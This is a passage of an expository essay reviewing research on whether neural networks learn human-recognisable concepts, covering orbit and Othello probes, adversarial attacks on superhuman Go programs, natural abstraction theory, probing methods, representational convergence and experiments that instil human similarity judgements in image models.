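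On the real data, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models where one model's formula fitted a problem better than the other's. The better-fitting formula was also more scientifically valid only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem included a resonance peak that does not exist. How well GPT-6 fitted the real data on a problem was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with whether it found the hidden law in the matching simulation.

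### Does the probe predict transfer?

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's. They trained five kinds of network on lists of moves, without showing them the board. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time, so it seemed to be tracking the game. But its D-IB was only 0.62, lower than the 0.84 scored by an identical network with no Othello training.

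The trained network was most likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. Its D-IB was 0.46 for these boards and 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves. Grouping boards by their allowed next moves is reasonable for a network trained only to predict moves, but it doesn't help the network work out who has more tiles.

To test whether the probe predicts performance on new tasks, the researchers fine-tuned all the networks, with and without Othello training, on three questions about the board, such as which player had more tiles. They report that networks with better probe scores did better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. However, they omit the signs of these correlations. Recalculating them from the paper's tables, using its ratio of the two scores, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), gives correlations of the same size, but networks with higher ratios did worse. For example, the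 correlation between this ratio and accuracy on a question about the edge squares is −0.96.

A single untrained network accounts for much of this correlation. Its nearly random answers gave it an R-IB of 0.23 and a D-IB of 0.99, and so a ratio of about 23, while no other network's ratio was above 5. Without it, the correlation shrinks to −0.43. R-IB alone correlates with higher accuracy on the three questions (0.53 to 0.77), but D-IB correlates with lower accuracy (about −0.7). The claim that better probe scores mean better transfer therefore has mixed support at best. Othello training lowered the transformer's D-IB but raised its accuracy on who had more tiles from 75% to 96%, so a good deal of what it learned about the game was useful for another task.

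### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of choices in its design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol with a random starting representation. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to recover the coordinates from its representations, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared in those representations as four fuzzy clouds. A network can't calculate distances precisely from such rough positions, and it needs those distances to work out gravity.

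They therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let errors build up as the network predicted from its own earlier predictions, and the simulated planets crashed into the sun or flew off into space. They then added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct such errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the best network with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

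The network still had not learned Newtonian mechanics. When Liu and colleagues gave it the planet's last 100 positions, they could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from the network's representations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When they limited the input to the last two positions, they could read the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9.

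Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The term in brackets is the distance the planet moved in the last step, and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A network given only two positions almost has to compute something like the acceleration to predict the next one. With 100 positions, it can instead fit a curve through them and extend it.

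Each network arrived at one of two human-recognisable abstractions, a force or an ellipse, by learning to predict positions, without being taught either concept. This is evidence that developers don't have to supply human concepts directly. But Liu and colleagues tried a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two. A scientist studying something without a known law would not know which window to choose.

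The two concepts also suit different tasks. The network with the long memory predicted orbits more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse method's greater resistance to noise. Newton's law still applies when a spacecraft fires its engine or a third large body comes close, but an ellipse is then little help. Liu and colleagues plausibly speculate that the force network would adapt better to such cases. They looked for the force inside the network but did not give the network a new task that depended on it.

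Their simulated world was also simpler than the original, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Their results strongly suggest that design choices affect which concept a network learns, but they don't show whether the same changes would have been enough for Vafa and colleagues' varied solar systems.

A network may form a representation that people recognise, such as a map, and still not fit new examples into it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The network saw code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates, yet its representations came to form a recognisable map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on them using mainly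 one kind of question at a time. Learning the new cities through questions about angles also improved the network's answers to every other kind of question about them, but after learning them through distances, it could use them only for distance questions.

### How superhuman Go programs lost to a simple tactic

Go programs are an older and more dramatic example, because they were far better than any person at the task they had trained on. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Yet the attacking program played Go badly enough that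 amateurs could beat it.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring while KataGo did not defend it. The same trick worked on other superhuman programs, and people could learn it. According to *Human games*, a set of game records from the project, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine used it successfully in 14 of 15 games against a top program on a public server.

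KataGo's developer suggested that convolution might be to blame, because it could lead a network to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this idea along with two other defences:

- **Practice positions.** KataGo's training had included hand-made examples of the ring attack since December 2022. The resulting versions easily beat the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024.
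- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in turn for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of its games.
- **A different network.** They built a strong Go program on a transformer, which doesn't share convolution's preference for local patterns. A ring attacker beat it 78% of the time.

These figures are for programs that examined 65,536 positions per move. The defences did make attacks harder and increase the computation they required. A new attacker beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, but defending against new variants was difficult.

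A person would see the variants as the same trick with a bigger ring or different stones inside it. Someone who has grasped the idea can apply it to a ring of any size. The programs learned to handle the rings they had encountered but not rings in general, which makes this some of the best evidence for the reliability claim. But a simple procedure that traces connected stones and counts the empty points around them would also work for every ring, even if nobody thought of them as rings, so the result doesn't prove that the programs needed a human concept.

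The newest program in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for today's versions. The transformer result still suggests that changing the network is not enough by itself.

An agent learned to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles, so its skill had carried over to the new levels, but it was using the skill to go right instead of to get the coin. In training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same rewards.

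### Choosing a fair variation

The best test of rival rules is a case where their predictions differ widely. In Yuan and Liu's example, releasing the object from rest would distinguish the two laws even with a crude instrument. At the moment they chose to measure, the predicted distances differ by about 0.14. If the instrument's typical error is 0.1, one release would identify the right law about 75% of the time, and the average of 16 releases would do so more than 99% of the time.

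The solver must also have the information the new task requires. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so neither a person nor a machine could work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in their larger test by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training examples. They also found a similar failure when the two bodies had comparable masses.

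A task may present information in a form that one kind of solver can hardly use. People see at once that two points on a chart are close together, but the network with 7,000 unrelated symbols had to learn this. A tester can check whether a system has this problem by testing the simple parts of the task separately, such as identifying which of two points is nearer to the sun. If the system fails at that, its failure on forces is not evidence about whether it has grasped gravity.

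Another solver that succeeds with exactly the same inputs also helps, because it shows that those inputs are enough for the task. The oracle in the orbit experiment received masses and velocities that the network had to infer. Its success therefore shows that a learner that knew the states could do the task, but not that the positions and the few known forces were enough.

The inductive bias probe tests only whether answers are consistent with a proposed set of states, so it doesn't penalise them merely for being unlike a person's. The tester still has to propose the states, and should include some that people would not normally use. Vafa and colleagues discovered what the Othello networks were doing only because they tried grouping boards by their legal next moves.

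Results also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. In the Othello experiments, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.36 after fine-tuning on 10 examples to 0.85 after 500, while its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. A comparison at only one of these sizes could make the same network look good or bad, so a tester should report results for several.

People and machines may also differ in their chances to learn during the test. KataGo's weights stayed fixed while the attacker trained against it repeatedly, whereas a human player who lost a ring of stones would be more careful in the next game. Tseng and colleagues made the contest fairer by letting the programs train against the attacks, so their results are stronger evidence of a missing concept than the original defeats.

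## Looking for human concepts inside a trained network

Liu and colleagues could read the force of gravity from a network they had trained only to predict positions. If capable systems usually pick up human concepts without being trained to, whether they need those concepts matters less in practice, because they will have them anyway.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the independent AI safety researcher John Wentworth made the most ambitious case that trained networks will learn human-recognisable concepts. He observes that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. When balls bounce around in a box, their collisions soon make their starting positions useless for prediction,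 and only the number of balls, their total energy and the size of the box still help. A mind with limited resources would therefore do well to track these few quantities and ignore the rest.

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. The first claim does not guarantee the other two, because the world could have short summaries that people have never noticed. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he says that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, and he treats the idea that training will make a system's internals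 reflect that structure as a further claim.

One objection to human-compatibility is that people's own concepts differ. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island off their route and track its position against the stars as they sail. Some anthropologists thought this island was a refuge for emergencies. Wentworth replied to such objections that a mind's needs affect which concepts it picks, but not which ones are available. He thinks the available concepts are roughly discrete, so there is a concept of a tree but no gradual series of almost-tree concepts. This would help explain how people can learn a word's meaning from a few examples.

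In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth puts the chance that the hypothesis basically fails at 10–20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI systems to have very alien concepts, replied that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expected much less overlap with human concepts that depend on the thinker, such as "easy to understand". By this reasoning, a program that advises nurses might well learn "blood infection" without help, but may be less likely to learn "can safely wait", which depends partly on what people value and how much risk they accept.

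### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, put part of this idea into mathematical form. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the temperature of a gas. Take two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | *X*₁) = 0 and H(Λ | *X*₂) = 0

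Mediation means that the two parts are independent given the latent, so once we know Λ, we learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other. In the redundancy condition, H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Λ when we know one part. The condition means that either part is enough to work out Λ. Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately, for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring either region, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

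Wentworth and Lorell also give the example of someone flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. It satisfies redundancy only roughly, because 1,000 flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03.

The side that came up more often in the first batch has the opposite strengths. We can nearly always tell which side it was from the second batch alone. We are unsure only when the coin's bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time. Our uncertainty is then roughly one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits (0.058 by exact calculation). But "mostly heads" does not satisfy mediation. If 900 of the first 1,000 flips were heads, we should expect about 900 in the next batch too, and we could not predict that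 from "mostly heads" alone.

Their central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left about the second latent once the first is known is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. For the coin, that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so someone who knows the bias can nearly always say which side came up more often. The theorem applies to any latents that meet the conditions, not just to cases as obvious as the coin.

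Suppose that two minds, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of working out her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, *X*₁ and *X*₂ each reveal it, so Bob's latent must reveal it too, because his accounts for everything that connects them. Conversely, Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure only if she can recover her latent from each of them separately.

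If Alice is a person and Bob is a machine, this result is promising for the explanation claim because it describes when a translation must exist. It does not show that the machine has a separate component for Alice's concept, since her latent may be only one of many things that follow from Bob's. Natural latents also do not exist for every pair of parts.

The theorem is less relevant to the human-likeness claim because it assumes that both minds already make the same predictions, whereas a buyer wants to find out whether a system will agree with people about new cases. For example, someone who thinks in terms of "grue" expects blue emeralds after time *t*, so the theorem does not apply when comparing that person with someone who expects green ones.

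### Gaps in the theory

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed an earlier version of the theory and found the basic idea plausible but the mathematics incomplete. One of their objections, that the theory measures whether information is present but not how hard it is to extract, applies equally to the newer theorem. Some mathematical functions are easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. If a machine scrambled a number with such a function before storing it, the stored version would fully determine the original, but nobody could work it out. Two minds could therefore share a concept in the theorem's sense and still be unable to translate it from one to the other.

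Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the answer depends on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre and the distance between the particles. The distance does not reveal the side, so the side is no longer redundant in this description. The theory does not determine which description is right. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two minds can agree on a description.

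A third objection was that the early theorems dealt with information that survives over infinite distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because it applies to any two parts and includes a margin of error.

The largest gap is that no theorem has shown that different kinds of mind will learn the same abstractions, or that these are short or discrete. Wentworth had called the claim about short summaries "basically proven", but later agreed that this was too strong. He and Lorell still offer only an informal argument for convergence. They argue that a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between the parts, so systems that have to compress information should tend to use it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates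 that the whole programme has between one and ten full-time researchers. For now, the case for convergence depends on what researchers find in trained networks.

### Clearer, then alien

Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, made a different prediction while he was at OpenAI. Hubinger (2019) reports it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warns that the account is his own interpretation. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah had found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker one. He expected this trend to continue until about human level, after which the concepts would remain crisp but become increasingly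 alien.

A strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts no such alien stage, because better systems would keep using the same concepts. Both views predict human-like concepts in systems somewhat below human level, so finding them there favours neither view. Systems that are far better than people at something are more informative.

Even the predicted improvement below human level has not shown up reliably. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people pictures that activated a single unit of a network strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked them which of two new pictures would activate it more. Across nine vision models, neither larger networks nor more training data made this task easier, and no newer model beat GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). However, the test covers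 only single units, and a network can spread one concept over many.

### How a probe reads a concept

To look for a concept across many units at once, researchers usually use a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept from a network's representation. Suppose they want to know whether a chess network represents the fact that White still has both bishops. They run thousands of positions through the network, record the numbers *h*₁ to *h*ₙ at one layer, and label each position "yes" or "no". They then look for weights that make

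*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

positive when the label is "yes" and negative when it is "no". If the formula also works on positions that they did not use to fit it, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to read.

A probe can find a concept in a network's activity even if the network did not work it out. In chess, for example, the bishops are visible on the board, so a probe might do just as well on the raw input. A complicated probe might calculate the concept by itself. The probe might also be detecting something that usually accompanies the concept, such as a large number of pieces still in play. Researchers therefore keep the probe simple and compare the result with probes on the raw input and on an untrained network.

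A probe that passes these checks still does not show that the network uses the concept. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained language networks on tasks where certain properties of a sentence, such as its tense, did not help. Probes could often detect these properties in the networks anyway. In artificial tasks, probes detected a property well above chance even when it was random noise. To find out whether a network relies on a concept, researchers have to alter or remove that concept and see whether the network's answers change.

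Ordinary probes also find only what researchers look for. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes a partial remedy. Researchers gave a probe a yes-or-no task and made it sort the cases into categories, without giving it labels for the categories. In BERT and another early language model, ELMo, this method recovered a familiar distinction between people and other named things. It also separated large numbers from small ones, a distinction that the standard linguistic labels did not make and the researchers had not asked for. People can easily recognise that distinction too.

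### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Language models learn from human writing, so finding human concepts in them is hardly surprising. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a better test because it learned chess only from the rules and games against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2021) probed its network for concepts such as king safety, threats and piece mobility, which programmers had written into Stockfish, a conventional chess program.

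The probes could predict many of these concepts more accurately from the network's internal layers than from the board itself, and their accuracy rose as AlphaZero trained. The network also learned piece values close to those in chess books, where a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine, although nobody had supplied these values. This is good evidence that a system can learn human concepts from the structure of a task alone.

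The match was incomplete. Many of the probe's largest errors in reading Stockfish's overall score came in positions where a queen was about to be captured. Stockfish's score described the current board, whereas AlphaZero's representation seems to have accounted for the coming loss. The researchers also broke the network's representations into components without using human labels. They could interpret some, but many remained unexplained.

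AlphaZero played far better than any person, so it is one of the few cases that can help distinguish Olah's conjecture from the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its network still contained human concepts, which counts against a sudden switch to alien ones at superhuman skill. But probes for human concepts cannot show how much else the network represented. Researchers later extracted some unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, so people could learn at least some of what else it represented.

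Chess is also an unusually favourable case for finding human concepts in a network, because its rules define the pieces and the goal, and people had already learned much of what wins from centuries of play. The result gives less reason to expect the same overlap in medicine or law, where people define many of the categories themselves.

### Do different models converge?

If the world favours certain concepts, networks of different designs should come to represent things alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. Each network has its own internal code, so they could not compare the networks' numbers directly. Instead, for each picture, they found the ten others that each network represented most similarly to it, then counted how many appeared in both networks' lists. If two networks share three of the ten, they score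 0.3 for that picture.

More capable vision models agreed more with one another. Better language models, which read only captions, also agreed more with vision models, which saw only the pictures. The best score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16, compared with 0.01 for networks that chose neighbours at random from about 1,000 pictures. So the agreement isn't just chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a difference in how the models represent things.

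Maria Brbić's group at EPFL, a Swiss university, asked what such scores mean, according to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* The group's *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. The researchers shuffled the data to measure how high unrelated representations would score, then corrected for this. After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the overall layout of the representations. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were. Two models might both place cats near lynxes, for example, but at different distances.

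Shared training data could explain much of the remaining agreement. James Betker of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2024), observed that almost any large enough model ends up at the same point when trained on the same data for long enough. People choose what to photograph and how to caption it, so models trained on photographs and captions may agree because they have all learned human habits.

Models of molecules are less open to this explanation. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins, some given strings of symbols and others three-dimensional structures. Their representations were highly similar, and some kinds of model became more alike as they improved. On structures very unlike their training data, however, nearly all the models produced representations that held little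 information, and these were similar only because they lacked detail. Agreement among models also does not show that they share human concepts, so scientists would still have to find out what the common representation means.

Models can also behave alike on familiar cases and differ on new ones. Chan, Lang and Jenner's evidence against convergence includes a 2019 study by McCoy, Min and Linzen, who fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started with the same trained weights and were fine-tuned on the same examples, but in different orders. They scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

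*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker hypothesis that better fits this mixed record. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because both had to swim fast. Squid live in the same water but have no backbone, and look quite different. Likewise, systems may form the same concepts when their data, tasks and designs are similar, and may form different ones when any of these changes.

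Its main example concerns image networks, which can misclassify a photograph after tiny changes to it. Stanislav Fort and a colleague built a classifier that looks at each picture at several resolutions and must give consistent answers. Attacks on this classifier changed pictures in ways that made sense to people. For example, an attack that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. Training on photographs was enough for human-like concepts to emerge, but only in a network with a suitable design.

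### Addition on a clock face

A network can also generalise almost perfectly by a method that hardly anyone would think of. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 9 is 5. Their version had 113 numbers instead of 12, and the network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but much later in training it got almost all of the rest right.

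When the researchers worked out the calculation inside the network, they found trigonometry. The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines two angles using standard identities such as

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* × cos *B* − sin *A* × sin *B*

On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 9 is at 270°. These angles add up to 510°, which is one full turn plus 150°, the position of 5. The network gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, the maximum.

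The neighbouring answers score almost as high as the correct one, so a single hand does not separate them well. The network solves this by using several hands that turn at different speeds. The table shows how a second hand, five times as fast, would help with 8 + 9 on the 12-hour clock.

| Possible answer | Score from slow hand | Score from fast hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
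| 6 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answer scores only 0.13 less than the right one with one hand, but a full point less with two. The network used five hands for a clock with 113 numbers, where one hand would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer.

This is a clear counterexample to the general form of the reliability claim. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network doesn't do this, yet it gets unseen pairs right. But its success is narrow, because it would need new training to handle a clock with 114 numbers, while someone who understands the wrapping could switch at once.

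The case also shows that people can come to understand a network's unfamiliar method. Sines, cosines and rotation are human-recognisable abstractions, even if nobody would choose them for this sum, and anyone with school trigonometry could follow the method once the researchers had described it. The researchers were helped by having a tiny network and a task they fully understood. Chan, Lang and Jenner also point to a 2023 study of related tasks in which networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations. An accurate description of one network may therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

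## Adding or removing concepts and measuring what changes

In an intervention, researchers change a human concept inside a network and measure the effect. This gives stronger evidence that the concept helps the network than simply finding it there. Networks with more human-like concepts may also be larger or have trained on more data, and either could explain why they do better on new cases. If researchers add a concept to one of two copies of a network and treat the copies alike in every other way, a consistent difference between them must come from the addition.

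Treating the copies alike means giving both the same amount of data and computing power, and keeping them about equally good at their original task. A network that gets better or worse overall will also get better or worse at handling new cases, regardless of the concept's effect.

### What 491 image models had in common

In a correlational study, *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 human judgements of how similar pictures are. A model counted as human-like if the pictures it represented as similar were the ones people judged similar. All the models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

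The most human-like models were best at learning new categories from a few examples and at recognising difficult pictures, but the least human-like models did better than those in the middle. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image models tend to get wrong, the five most human-like models averaged 60% accuracy, the five least human-like 31%, and five in the middle 10%.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this U-shape by treating learning as a conversation. A teacher describes a new object by saying which of two familiar objects it is more like. If the student sees similarities differently, some of the teacher's answers will be misleading. When the share of misleading answers is ε, each answer gives the student

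*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With no misleading answers, this is 1 bit. It falls to 0.53 when ε is 0.1 and to 0.03 when ε is 0.4, at which point the student needs about 34 times as many answers. When half the answers are misleading, they are useless. Beyond that they become useful again, because a student who knows that nine answers in ten are misleading can reverse them all.

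The theory explains the success of the most human-like models better than that of the least human-like ones. A model whose concepts had nothing to do with ours would agree with people about half the time, which is the worst point on the curve. The statistical test also used each model's distance from the average model, not from 50% agreement. Every model in the BEiT family was very unlike people and learned well from few examples, so something else about BEiT's design or training could explain part of the upturn.

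After the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy on ImageNet itself, the correlation between a model's distance from the average and its accuracy on ImageNet-A was between 0.15 and 0.24, depending on the measure of similarity. Other common causes remain possible. Models first trained on a larger version of ImageNet tended to be both more human-like and better at learning from few examples, so the extra data may have produced both advantages. The researchers conclude that human-likeness is often sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary. The claim that it is not necessary is safer, since some successful models that are unlike people are enough to establish it.

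### Describing patterns in words

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, carried out an intervention in a game small enough to control closely. The board has 16 covered tiles, some red and some white. The player must uncover all the red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible, which is easier if the player can guess the likely pattern.

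The researchers got the patterns from people. They showed someone a board with one tile hidden, said that a very simple rule had produced the board, and asked what colour the hidden tile was. The next person saw the board with that guess filled in and a different tile hidden. After many turns, the boards showed patterns that people find natural. The researchers then trained a small network to make the same guesses, which it did with over 99% accuracy, and used it to generate a second set of boards without people choosing the colours. These boards were statistically similar to the first set, for instance in their number of red tiles.

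People played better on the human-made boards, but a network trained only on human-made boards played better on the machine-made ones. It had apparently learned the statistics of the patterns but not the shapes that people see in them.

Kumar and colleagues then gave the network an extra training task, which was to predict a numerical summary of a description of the hidden board while it played. In one version, the descriptions came from people, who often mentioned lines, shapes or letters. In another, the descriptions listed the row and column of every red tile. In a third, the network had to predict the board itself. The lists and the boards left nothing out, so they should have worked at least as well as the human descriptions if information was all that mattered.

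All three extra tasks improved the network's play on the human-made boards. Only training with the human descriptions made it play those boards better than the machine-made ones, which it played worse than it had without any extra task. The version that learned from lists still did better on the machine-made boards.

This is good evidence for the human-likeness claim, but it also shows that human-likeness can make performance worse on some problems. For a real problem that resembled the machine-made boards, leaving out the human descriptions would have worked better.

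The concepts did not have to come from human descriptions. The researchers also used DreamCoder, a system that writes short programs for drawing each board and saves frequently used sequences as new commands. One of these commands drew what a person had called a "U shape". Training on DreamCoder's summaries made the network's play human-like when DreamCoder could save commands, but did not clearly do so when it couldn't. The important step may be breaking patterns into reusable parts, which people and DreamCoder both do.

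The result with programs also helps address a possible flaw in the comparison between descriptions. The sentences had been turned into numbers by RoBERTa, a language model that learned from human writing and so may have encoded "a U shape" better than a list of coordinates. DreamCoder's summaries did not go through RoBERTa, yet they had a similar effect. It remained unclear whether any of this would carry over from boards of 16 tiles to ordinary photographs.

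### Teaching image models what belongs together

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to add human concepts to large image models. These models are often good at fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, but they represent broad categories poorly. People would group lizards with other animals, but one standard model placed them close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

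The researchers started from an existing collection of 4.7 million human choices. For each choice, a person saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The collection covers 1,854 objects and 12,340 people. It is large for a psychology dataset but has too few pictures to retrain an image model well. When the researchers fine-tuned models on these choices directly, the models nearly always became worse at recognising ImageNet categories from one example.

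They therefore used the choices to adjust a single "teacher", an image model called SigLIP that had learned from pictures and their captions. They left SigLIP's own weights alone and added one formula,

*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*

which turns each representation *x* into a new one, *x*′. The numbers in *W* and *b* are the only things the teacher learns from people. To find the odd one out, the teacher works out a similarity score *S* for each pair of pictures, by multiplying their representations number by number and adding up the results. The probability that *a* and *b* belong together, leaving *c* as the odd one out, is then

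exp(*S*ₐᵦ) / (exp(*S*ₐᵦ) + exp(*S*ₐ꜀) + exp(*S*ᵦ꜀))

where *S*ₐᵦ is the score for *a* and *b*, and so on. Suppose the scores are 2 for a lizard and a dog, 1 for the lizard and a fern, and 0 for the dog and the fern. The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the teacher picks the fern with a probability of 67%, the dog with 24% and the lizard with 9%.

The researchers adjusted *W* and *b* until these probabilities came close to people's choices, including how divided people were likely to be. They also penalised unnecessary changes, which helped preserve the fine distinctions SigLIP already made. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Guessing would give 33%, and the most any model could be expected to reach is about 67%, because people disagree with one another.

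The teacher then judged 10 million new sets of three ImageNet photographs. The researchers had sorted the photographs into 500 groups by their representations, and each set had two photographs from one group and one from another. Finally, they fine-tuned several other image models, the "students", to match the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from the students' original weights.

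To test the students, the team collected new choices from 473 people. On the hardest sets, which had three pictures from quite different categories, a standard model called ViT-B agreed with the majority of people 36% of the time before the training and 68% afterwards. A single person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The model could exceed this without being more human than people, because a majority vote is less erratic than one person's choice and the model had learned from an average of many people. The students' uncertainty also correlated more strongly with how long people took to choose, at about 0.5 compared with less than 0.2 before the training.

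The training also improved results on tasks with right answers. When the models had to sort new pictures after seeing one labelled example of each category, performance improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. In another test, a model might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. All the models got better at this. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

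### How much of the gain came from people

The students had learned from a strong teacher as well as from human judgements, so the teacher alone might explain the gains. To check this, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP as the teacher, leaving out the formula they had fitted to human choices. This control keeps the kind and amount of training the same and removes only the human choices. The table shows how often three of the students agreed with people on the hardest sets.

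| Student | Before training | After copying the original teacher | After copying the teacher fitted to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

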